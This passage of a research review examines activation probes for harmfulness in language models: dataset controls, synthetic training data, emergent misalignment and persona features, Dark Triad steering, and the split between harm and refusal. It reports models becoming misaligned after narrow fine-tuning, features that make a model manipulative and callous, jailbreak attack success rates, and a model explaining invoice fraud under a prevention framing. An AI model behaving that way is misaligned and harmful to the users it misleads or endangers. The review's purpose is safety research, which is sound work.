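where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and *h*₁ and *h*₀ are those for the harmful one. If the probe accepts the safe statement (0.92 and 0.08) and rejects the harmful one (0.11 and 0.89), the index is about 0.17. If it accepts both, the index approaches 1. A second measure, polar consistency, compares acceptance of one statement with rejection of its opposite, and becomes negative when the scores conflict. It is close to zero both for a perfect probe and for one that always answers 0.5, so it can't identify a good probe by itself.

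As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between the negated and the independently worded pairs changed these scores by only 0.030 and 0.073. The scores therefore depended much more on whether the negation was meaningful than on how the pairs were written.

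The separation was fairly weak, however. Sadiekh and colleagues found an accuracy of 75% or more in only 28% of layers in models with at least two billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Where larger models reached that accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that always answers 0.5. A probe that gave safe statements a belief of 0.71 and harmful ones 0.29 would have the same index.

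It's also unclear whether the property is harm. The harmful statements are mostly stereotypes, which are false as well as offensive, and adding "Yes" or "No" invites a judgement of truth. A probe for truth would pass all these checks. Testing on false but harmless statements, such as "Cats are not mammals", would help tell the two apart.

### How many kinds of example

A probe may also fail because its training examples cover too few of the situations in which harm occurs. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied this for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on conversations written by four language models and tested them on 14 datasets from other sources.

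Three of the four collections for harmful replies pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that responds only to the prompt's subject scores at chance. When the generators received only a definition and an example, 590 conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 for harmful replies. This is far better than the collapse that Wang and colleagues found, but the comparison is loose because they measured accuracy on prompts.

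In one of the three paired collections, the harmless replies are refusals written from a template, so a probe could use a different shortcut, detecting these refusals rather than harm. The other two are a better test because they pair a harmful course of action with a harmless one. When the generators were given more detailed instructions, the average AUROC on those two was 0.93 and 0.97.

Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement, and how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on the other kinds.

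| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples for half the gain, all kinds mixed** | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| **Examples for half the gain, one kind only** | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| **AUROC on other kinds, synthetic text** | .98 | .86 | .80 |
| **AUROC on other kinds, collected test sources** | .87 | .75 | .59 |

Individual kinds of conversation were about equally easy to learn for all three properties, but instruction-following needed many more examples because learning one kind of failure, such as an unjustified refusal, helped little with another, such as contradicting a document. More examples of the same kind don't solve this. When one of the generators was given brief instructions, increasing the training set from 80 to 590 examples lowered the average AUROC for this property from 0.78 to 0.71, possibly because the probe was learning that generator's habits.

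The AUROC on other kinds is a form of convergent evidence because it tests whether one probe works across different instances of the same supposed property. By this standard, "high-stakes" looks more like a single property than "follows the instruction" does. But the last two rows of the table suggest that synthetic text makes all three look more unified than they are. Conversations that a language model writes under one definition may resemble one another more than conversations from independent sources do.

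### Synthetic, rewritten and borrowed text

Whether synthetic examples can replace natural ones depends on what they are used for. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would translate, summarise or otherwise process harmful texts, most of which an uncensored model had written. To check whether using synthetic texts affected the results, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and kept 184 pairs of real and rewritten posts. They found no significant differences in how models responded to the two versions, which offers some reassurance about using synthetic examples for this kind of test.

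With 184 pairs, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. If the two versions led to different outcomes in a fifth of the pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference in harmful response rates would be about 6 percentage points. A rewritten post also keeps a real person's subject and argument, unlike a post invented from scratch. Most importantly for probes, two posts can produce the same behaviour but different activations. Training a probe to tell the real posts from the rewritten ones would show whether a harm probe could rely on the difference.

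Human judgement can't settle this either. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system in which language models play personas and write harmful comments. It reports that people identified harmful and harmless comments with an average accuracy of 88.8%, and that their agreement was good (kappa = 0.70). The labels are therefore mostly right. But a caricature of a troll would be even easier to recognise than a real one, so high accuracy doesn't show that the comments are realistic.

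Checkervarty compared synthetic and collected examples for training probes. Probes trained on examples from the same source as the test reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on synthetic examples written to match that source levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more synthetic examples didn't close the gap. Unrealistic synthetic text may explain some of the gap. But a probe trained and tested on the same source can also rely on that source's quirks, such as a refusal template, so some of its advantage may come from another shortcut.

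Training on off-policy replies, which another model or a person wrote, creates a further problem for probes that monitor a model's replies. If every harmful reply comes from an uncensored model and every harmless one from the model under study, the probe might learn to recognise text that the model under study is unlikely to write. It would then miss harmful replies in that model's own style. Wehner and Fritz avoided this in their toxicity study by collecting both kinds of reply from Gemma itself.

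*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) examines this problem. According to Checkervarty's summary, the way researchers obtain examples matters much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for those that depend on the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. Psychologists' definition of aggression depends on intent, so off-policy examples may be especially risky for an aggression probe. Checkervarty's own study doesn't test this, because Gemma and the other models only read conversations that someone else had written.

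### Which controls rule out which shortcuts

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Bag of words** | Vocabulary alone explains the score | Length, punctuation, word order and topic |
| **Shuffled labels** | Overfitting or copied texts explain the score | Any consistent difference between the two sets |
| **Untrained model** | Cues that need no learning explain the score | Topics and styles that a trained model recognises |
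| **Harmless twins** | Anything the twins share, such as topic or phrasing | Properties that change along with harm, such as truth |
| **"Not" replaced by "ttt"** | Insensitivity to the meaning of a negation | Truth or approval in place of harm |
| **Other people's datasets** | The habits of one compiler | Habits that many compilers share |
| **Natural or self-generated text** | The style of a particular generator | Topic, and the quirks of a particular source |

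The first three controls cost little because they need no new texts, and they can expose a bad contrast dataset before anyone spends money on a better one. Twins and independent datasets cost more, and a probe that succeeds on one may fail on the other. Wu and Wei's pairs control wording closely but share an author, while Checkervarty's tests come from many sources but sometimes leave the format of the reply uncontrolled. Training a probe on one group's pairs and testing it on another group's twins would combine the two tests.

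Even with that test, the probe might be detecting something other than harm, such as illegality. Requests for counterfeit banknotes are both harmful and illegal, while requests for stage money are neither, so a probe for illegality would separate them as well as a probe for harm. To rule out illegality, the test would also need harmful requests that are legal, such as how to humiliate a shy colleague, and illegal requests that hurt nobody.

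## Inside a model, is harmfulness one thing or many?

A fraud probe and a weapons probe may both work well because they respond to the same property. If a language model represents all harm in one way, the probes are nearly interchangeable, and their names are more specific than what they detect. If it represents each kind of harm separately, a single "harmfulness" score combines several properties, and its meaning depends on the examples used to train the probe. Researchers have studied this by comparing the directions that probes use, and by altering a model to see which harmful behaviours change together.

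### Fifty-five probes, one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of 55 subcategories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A probe's weights form a vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The usual way to compare two arrows **u** and **v** is cosine similarity,

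cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Shah and colleagues compared all 55 arrows at once by calculating their effective rank. A method called singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for as much of the arrows' total squared length as possible, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. If these directions account for amounts σ₁², σ₂² and so on, the effective rank is the smallest number *m* for which

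(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

The probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, whereas 55 vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would have an effective rank of 53.

Shah and colleagues don't report cosines, but the effective rank allows a rough estimate. If the probe vectors are equally long and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the first direction accounts for *c* + (1 − *c*)/55 of the total. For that to reach 0.95, *c* must also be about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. On this evidence, the probes for weapons and tax planning are almost identical. A single direction also dominated in a second model, Qwen2 7B, but accounted for a smaller share.

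Shah and colleagues then pushed the activations away from the dominant direction. Llama's share of safe replies to a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 89% to nearly 100%, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 94% to 50%. The same attack always succeeded against Qwen, with or without the push. The direction affects Llama's behaviour, but they don't report pushing the activations along a random direction for comparison. Removing the dominant direction from Llama instead raised the share of safe replies by only two percentage points.

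### What the probes share besides harm

The 55 probes may point in similar directions because they share a baseline, even if the model represents the harms quite differently from one another. Each probe contrasts a harm with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so anything that distinguishes the harmful collection as a whole from Alpaca will push all the probes the same way.

The effect is easy to see for probes that use differences between averages. Let **a** be the average activation for the Alpaca prompts, **s** whatever the harmful prompts have in common, and **d**ₖ whatever is particular to subcategory *k*. The probe for that subcategory is then

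**w**ₖ = (**s** − **a**) + **d**ₖ.

The part in brackets is the same for every probe. It may contain harm, but it also contains any difference in length, phrasing or subject between the two collections. If the particular parts are equally long and at right angles to one another and to the shared part, the cosine between two probes is

|**s** − **a**|² / (|**s** − **a**|² + |**d**|²).

For two probes to have a cosine of 0.95, the part they share must be about 4.4 times as long as the part particular to each. Choosing harmless texts that are less like the harmful ones would lengthen the shared part and raise the cosine, even if the model represented harm in the same way. Shah and colleagues fitted their probes by gradual training rather than by averaging, but using the same harmless texts for every probe should have a similar effect. Maruyama and Pace found the directions for several crimes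 close together even in an untrained model.

Other results suggest that the shared part is not simply harm. When Shah and colleagues tested the probes together on harmful requests and school mathematics problems from other datasets, average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. They also listed the words that individual probes scored highest. The top ten for weapons in one layer and the top ten for data theft in another had nine words in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which seem more typical of local news than of either harm.

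The information that separates the harmful prompts from the Alpaca prompts is spread over more than one direction. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes trained on what was left were still about 87% accurate. This is what one would expect if the two sets of prompts differ in many ways. The accuracies are hard to interpret, because holding out a tenth of 20 prompts leaves only two for testing. If the researchers instead split the data by token, words from the same prompt could appear in both the training and test sets.

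The small differences between the 55 arrows might still reflect different kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues sorted the arrows into clusters and compared these with the dataset's broader categories, using an index that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Either the model doesn't group harms as the dataset does, or ten prompts are too few to locate a harm precisely.

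Training probes to distinguish one harm from another, such as weapons from scams, would be more informative. Subtracting one probe from another gives **d**ⱼ − **d**ₖ, so the shared part, including Alpaca's contribution, cancels out. If such probes worked on new prompts from other sources, the model would have to represent some difference between the two subjects, even if a common direction accounted for 95% of the original probe vectors.

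### One bad lesson, many bad habits

Emergent misalignment is better evidence for a single property, because a model trained on one kind of harm can start to produce others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

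The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside these copies. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at a time. Their method had four steps.

1. They ran the original model and the retrained copies on 44 test prompts and measured how much the activity of each of 2.1 million features had risen.
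2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.
3. They kept the ten that made its replies most misaligned without making them incoherent, and checked that subtracting these from the retrained copies reduced misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, to work out what it represented.

One of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responded mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others, whichever field the training answers came from. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens those who would give it, so the model takes on their other habits too.

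The same study also contains some of the best evidence that harmfulness is several things. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. The copies also differed in ways that don't show up in a single misalignment score. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

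Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Adding individual features produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for passages linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

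If the features come from such stories, harmful behaviours may occur together in a model because they occur together in fiction. A villain who poisons people usually also lies and admires tyrants. A model that had learned this stereotype would show a general tendency towards harm even if poisoning and lying had little else in common.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional subspace (a set of four directions) for each of four fields, including code and sports. On a scale where 1 means identical, these subspaces overlapped at 0.513 on average, compared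 with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

But when Nadaf contrasted styles of speaking instead, such as formal and casual, the subspaces for different fields overlapped even more, at 0.801. Any contrast that barely changes from field to field will produce a high overlap, so the 0.513 alone is weak evidence for a common representation of harm. The reckless-speaker subspace lay mostly outside the style subspace, so it captures more than tone.

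Nadaf's interventions are more convincing. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned replies at rates of up to 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Bad medical advice may be one expression of a general disposition, in which case removing that disposition would eliminate both the advice and the misalignment. Alternatively, the removal may have left the model unable to imitate any reckless adviser, which would prevent the misalignment without showing that harms share anything beyond that role.

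### The same harm in another format

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the content and format of the training data separately. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice to a programmer. Their aesthetics dataset contains odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, rather than harmful advice, yet training on it also produces misalignment. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each retrained model. The table gives the average cosine between pairs of these directions.

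| Training data of the two models | What they share | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical advice and aesthetic chat (Qwen)** | Conversational format | .80 |
| **Medical advice and medical code (Qwen)** | Content | .46 |
| **Medical advice and aesthetic code (Qwen)** | Neither | −.12 |
| **Medical advice and financial advice (Olmo)** | Advice format | .77 |
| **Financial advice and insecure code (Olmo)** | Neither | .18 |
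| **Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo)** | Neither | −.04 |

This is close to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with content as the trait and format as the method. The directions fail Campbell and Fiske's harder requirement because those for the same content in two formats are less similar (.46) than those for different content in one format (.80). For example, the direction from a model trained on dangerous medical advice is more similar to the direction from one trained to like bad recorder music than to the direction from one trained on the same medical advice in code.

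A general direction for harm should also appear when two harmful datasets share neither content nor format. The cosines for insecure code, .18 and −.04, are little evidence of one. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, misalignment rose instead of falling.

Some of the low cosines may come from noise. Changing the format of the data roughly halved the rate of misaligned replies, and a direction extracted from a weaker effect is probably less accurate. Comparing directions from two models trained on the same data with different random seeds would show how high the cosines could go. Low cosines also don't rule out a shared feature, such as the toxic persona feature that was active in GPT-4o after training on either advice or code. A misalignment direction combines everything that differs between two sets of activations. If one shared feature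 accounted for a tenth of the squared length of each of two such directions, and the rest had nothing in common, their cosine would be only .10.

The format problem also affects a finding about the parts of a model that produce misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in three retrained copies of Qwen2.5 3B. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies, whereas randomly chosen sets of five would share fewer than 0.001 heads on average. In the copy trained on financial advice, restoring the original model's output at the top five heads reduced misaligned replies from 51% to 13%, while restoring it at randomly chosen heads resulted in 55%. In the medical copy, restoring the top five heads reduced misaligned replies from 39% to 23%, and restoring random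 heads reduced them to 34%.

These heads evidently contribute to misalignment, at least on the nine prompts in that test. But each of the three copies was trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so the heads they share may be specific to bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir also used the same 50 pairs of replies, all generated by the medical copy, to define the direction for every copy, which would make the three rankings more alike. Repeating the ranking with a copy trained on insecure code would be a much harder test of whether the same heads matter beyond bad advice.

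Even the length of training answers can affect the conclusion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again, then aligned, over several cycles.

### Exploiting people without deceiving them

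The most direct argument that harms are separate inside a model comes from an attempt to give a model an unpleasant personality. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for features in Llama 3.3 70B related to the Dark Triad, three traits that psychologists often study together: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour).

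Researchers took 140 items from four Dark Triad questionnaires and had a language model respond to each in two roles, one manipulative and one kind. They then selected the three features whose activity best distinguished the manipulative responses. These were already labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they chose three more features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic".

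The researchers added each set of features to the model's activations and tested it with a standard Dark Triad questionnaire and a new 12-item task about how it would act in everyday situations. The model also judged 20 moral dilemmas, in half of which the harm brings little benefit, and played a game in which it could mislead another player about which option paid more.

| Condition | 12-item task (1–5) | Questionnaire (1–5) | Accepts harm for little benefit | Accepts harm for large benefit |
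|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered model** | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| **Features from contrasting roles, added** | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| **Same features, subtracted** | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| **Features chosen by label, added** | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| **Instruction to be Machiavellian** | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

The features from contrasting roles made the model more exploitative, grandiose and aggressive on the 12-item task. For instance, its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. On a separate empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the ability to read other people's emotions fell only slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50. People with high Dark Triad scores show a similar combination. But the model's scores on the task's two deception items didn't change, and neither did its choices in the game. Berg and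 Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms.

The game can't support this conclusion, because the model gave the same answers even when told to be deeply Machiavellian, so a subtler change probably wouldn't have affected them either. The two deception items are more informative because the Machiavellian instruction did raise their scores. Under that instruction the 12 items averaged 4.83, or 58 points out of 60, so the two deception items must have scored at least 8 out of 10 between them. Adding the features left both at 1, the lowest possible score.

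Whether the features affected deception depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla's two deception items concern letting a colleague take the blame and concealing a car's defect from a buyer. They classified allowing a useful misunderstanding to continue as exploitation, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.6. They classified taking credit for a team's work as grandiosity, and its score rose from 2 to 4. In one of the dilemmas, the altered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. All three behaviours deceive somebody, so the boundary between exploitation and deception depends partly on how Berg and Lulla sorted the items.

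Berg and Lulla also report that features chosen by label change the model's descriptions of itself but not what it would do. This is true of the 12-item task, where the score fell slightly, but not of the dilemmas, where those features raised acceptance of harm about as much as the features from contrasting roles did. The comparison on the 12-item task also favoured the features from contrasting roles, because Berg and Lulla used them to find the number of features and the strength of intervention that raised scores on that task and the questionnaire. They then applied the same settings to the features chosen by label.

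Subtracting the features should have made the model less willing to accept harm in the dilemmas, but its acceptance roughly doubled. Perhaps any strong disturbance has this effect, as may have happened when Lee and colleagues manipulated their "aggression neurons". Adding random features of the same strength would show how much of the increase is related to the Dark Triad.

Berg and Lulla's figures for individual features are suggestive at best. The feature for acting without consequences made the model more willing to retaliate and to ignore bullying, while the one for manipulation affected only items about exploitation, but each of these differences depends on one or two items. Together, the three features raised the 12-item score by 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although the researchers say it is more.

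The statistics make the results look firmer than they are. Berg and Lulla report an effect of 10.62 standard deviations on the 12-item task, while psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effect looks so large because the standard deviation comes from five runs of one model on the same items, which gave nearly identical answers. The change itself was 0.77 points on a five-point scale. More runs wouldn't help much, since the main uncertainty is whether other items, models and features would give the same pattern. The 12-item task is also new, and nobody has validated it independently.

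### Six kinds of toxicity

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of texts, 22,000 text openings, and more than 20 models. Each opening had Perspective scores for six attributes: general toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit language. The scores for general toxicity, insult and profanity correlated strongly with one another. The other three correlated only weakly with the rest.

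All the scores come from one tool, which should make them more alike, so the weak correlations are fairly good evidence that these attributes differ. But the correlations may be weak partly because some attributes are rare, as may also be true of proactive aggression in questionnaires. The average threat score was only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity.

The researchers then trained probes to predict each score from the activations at every layer. The probes predicted word-based attributes such as general toxicity better than threat, which depends more on context. Probes for sexually explicit language worked best in the lower layers, while those for identity attacks worked best somewhat higher, at the seventh layer. Before instruction training, the models also copied word-based attributes from the opening more readily than threat. Given a toxic opening, the worst of 25 continuations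 scored 0.67 on average for sexually explicit language and 0.54 for threat.

These differences show that "toxicity" covers properties that models handle differently, but the reason may have more to do with words and context than with harm. A model can detect profanity by recognising a word, but it needs context to tell whether "I know where you live" is a threat or part of an offer of a lift. Sarcasm also depends on context, so a probe for harmless sarcasm might well resemble the threat probe. Waldis and colleagues also rely on Perspective's ratings, including its errors, so a low score for the threat probe could mean that Perspective rates threats inconsistently. Applying each probe to the other five attributes would test more directly whether the model separates them.

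### Playing a hot-blooded child

If harm divides into kinds inside a model, they might be the kinds that psychologists find in people. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, used DeepSeek-V3 to play four eight-year-old boys: one reactively aggressive, one proactively aggressive, one both and one neither. Each boy went through eight situations, such as a push during an argument or an unattended pencil case, for a total of 1,920 runs. A language model then rated each boy's behaviour without being told which boy it was.

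The boys behaved as the theory predicts. On scales from 0 to 10, Alex averaged 7.3 for anger and 8.2 for sharing other people's feelings, while Bailey averaged 1.4 and 0.4. The ratings were very consistent from run to run. Fu concludes that such agents can accurately reproduce the subtypes of aggression.

But the instructions already contained these results. They described Bailey as not acting out of anger and having "almost no affective empathy", and Alex as lashing out when provoked but able to feel what others feel. The same procedure could produce a boy who is aggressive only towards left-handed people, with equally large effects and equally good reliability. Hiding the boys' identities from the rater prevents biased ratings, but the model is still following its instructions. The study therefore shows that DeepSeek can act out a description of reactive aggression, but not that it has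 separate mechanisms for reactive and proactive aggression, or that it would distinguish them without being told how.

Alex also scored high on traits that the instructions left out. His description doesn't mention wanting to dominate people, which is typical of proactive aggression. Yet when the boys shared out sweets, he scored 7.2 for dominance, close to Bailey's 7.5 and far above David's 1.4. By an ordinary *t*-test, the gap between Alex and Bailey could easily be chance (*p* ≈ .09). Alex also scored 6.0 for selfishness, compared with David's 1.1. DeepSeek seems to have added other unpleasant traits when playing an aggressive boy. The rater may also have scored Alex as domineering because he was angry.

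Fu compared the aggressive boys statistically only with David, not with one another. Interviews with real people about the same eight situations distinguished the kinds of aggression adequately in five, whereas the agents differed clearly in all eight. Fu suggests that detailed descriptions exaggerate boundaries that are less sharp in people. A study of how a model structures aggression would need to give it much less detail. If the instructions mentioned only that a boy loses his temper easily, a model with a human-like structure should make him quicker to see accidents as deliberate, but no more inclined to steal a pencil case.

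### Which experiment would decide?

Research on reactive and proactive aggression suggests that people have a general tendency towards aggression as well as specific kinds of it. The behaviour of language models looks broadly similar. Models trained on bad examples in one field also misbehave in others, and the benchmark comparisons showed that models that help with one kind of harm tend to help with the rest. Yet different training produces different patterns of misbehaviour. The general tendency in models may have quite different causes from the one in people, however, such as a stereotype of villains, a willingness to comply with any request or a format that the training examples share.

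To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to vary the kind of harm and the format independently, as Li and colleagues began to do, and also get rid of the common negative class. Suppose the harms are fraud, stalking, poisoning and dangerous medical advice, each written as advice, as code and as a scene in a story. Each harmful text has a harmless twin on the same subject in the same format, and subtracting the average for the twins gives one direction for each combination. If general harm, the particular kind and the format contribute independent shares *G*, *K* and *F* of a direction's squared length, and the rest is noise, the expected cosines are

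- *G* + *K* for the same harm in different formats,
- *G* + *F* for different harms in the same format, and
- *G* for different harms in different formats.

The table shows what each reading predicts if format accounts for 0.3 and noise for 0.1, leaving 0.6 for harm. The figures are invented.

| | One thing (*G* = .6, *K* = 0) | Many things (*G* = 0, *K* = .6) | General tendency plus kinds (*G* = .3, *K* = .3) |
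|---|---|---|---|
| **Same harm, different formats** | .6 | .6 | .6 |
| **Different harms, same format** | .9 | .3 | .6 |
| **Different harms, different formats** | .6 | 0 | .3 |

The first row is the same for all three readings, so a fraud probe that works in several formats can't show which reading is correct. The last row is the most informative, because only something general can raise the values there once the format and negative examples no longer match.

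Cosines show how a model arranges information, but not whether its behaviour depends on that arrangement. To test this, the researcher should also subtract the fraud direction while the model answers requests of all four kinds. The model's initial rate of harmful replies should be intermediate, so that it can rise or fall. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the rate. If harmfulness is one thing, help with all four harms should fall by about the same amount. If it is many, only help with fraud should fall. On the human pattern, help with all four should fall, but help with fraud should fall most. The test should also include harmless requests, such as help with a tax return. If the model stops helping with those too, the direction probably represents willingness to comply.

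## Does recognising a harmful request predict harmful behaviour?

A language model that recognises a harmful request may well refuse it, so detecting a harmful request doesn't necessarily predict a harmful reply. A probe for "harmfulness" could target whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse, or whether the reply is harmful. A model can also answer a harmful request without giving any harmful help, so the lack of a refusal doesn't mean the reply is harmful. The first case below comes from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026).

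| Request | What the model did | Harmful request? | Refusal? | Harmful reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A graphic depiction of domestic violence** | Llama declined | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent** | Qwen replied that there is no credible evidence for this | Yes | Arguably | No |
| **A plan to "assassinate procrastination"** | Qwen declined, then offered a plan to overcome procrastination | No | Yes | No |
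| **An article in which scientists predict a huge earthquake in Tokyo** | Llama wrote it | Yes | No | Yes |

For the first request, Li and colleagues applied two probes to Llama's activations at the end of the prompt, before it replied. The probe trained to detect harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, and the probe trained to predict unsafe replies gave 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and Llama refused it. Using the first score to predict Llama's behaviour would therefore have wrongly suggested a harmful reply.

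Some safety classifiers already judge requests separately from responses. *RealGuard* (2026), for example, describes one that gives separate verdicts on the request, the refusal and the reply.

### Knowing and refusing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that this direction does not represent harmfulness, although researchers had often assumed it did.

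They compared activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token before the reply, which follows some fixed markers that close the user's turn. They chose these points because models refused far less often without the markers, which suggested that refusal takes shape there. (Mishra and colleagues later repeated this and found that the models had mostly become incoherent rather than compliant.)

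Zhao and colleagues calculated the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted, both at the end of the instruction and just before the reply. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these activations were closer to the average for requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. Just before the reply, they were closer to the average for requests that got the same response, refusal or acceptance.

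Differences between these averages gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore added a question to each harmless request, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

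The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a model that was only refusing wouldn't say "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence because a refusal direction might encourage negative words such as "No". When a reader raised a similar point about the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. If so, the model might have kept saying "No" even if its assessment of the request had changed.

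*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the two directions in five model families. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 15 models by looking at requests that one model refused and another answered. Suppose that model A's harmfulness score ranks the requests A refused above those B refused in 70% of pairs. If B's score is measuring the same property of the requests, it will agree with A's ranking, and so will rank B's own refusals higher in only 30% of pairs. If each score instead follows its own model's decisions, both figures might be 70%. Mishra and colleagues' index is the sum of the two figures minus 1,

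Π = *π*_AB + *π*_BA − 1,

which is 0 in the first case (0.7 + 0.3 − 1) and 0.4 in the second (0.7 + 0.7 − 1).

The median index was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. The index for the model's probability of beginning with a refusal word was 0.45. The earlier activations therefore mostly reflect the request, while the later ones also reflect whether the model will refuse, much as Zhao and colleagues found.

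### A good detector or an independent one

Zhao and colleagues used the activations at the end of the instruction to build a detector called Latent Guard. It flags a request if those activations are more similar to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. On persuasive prompts that one Qwen model had not refused, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

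Latent Guard did less well when Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. With its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged as many harmless requests as the model wrongly refused, it caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. A classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases ranked the requests better than Latent Guard in every model, though this classifier had more training examples.

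Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply raised its detection rate to 44%. But at that position it was largely detecting whether the model was about to refuse, and it performed about as well as detectors built for that purpose. Such a detector can predict a refusal before the reply begins, but it is poor at catching harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. In one case, Gemma explained how people fabricate invoices after the user presented the question as fraud prevention, and Latent Guard missed the request at both positions.

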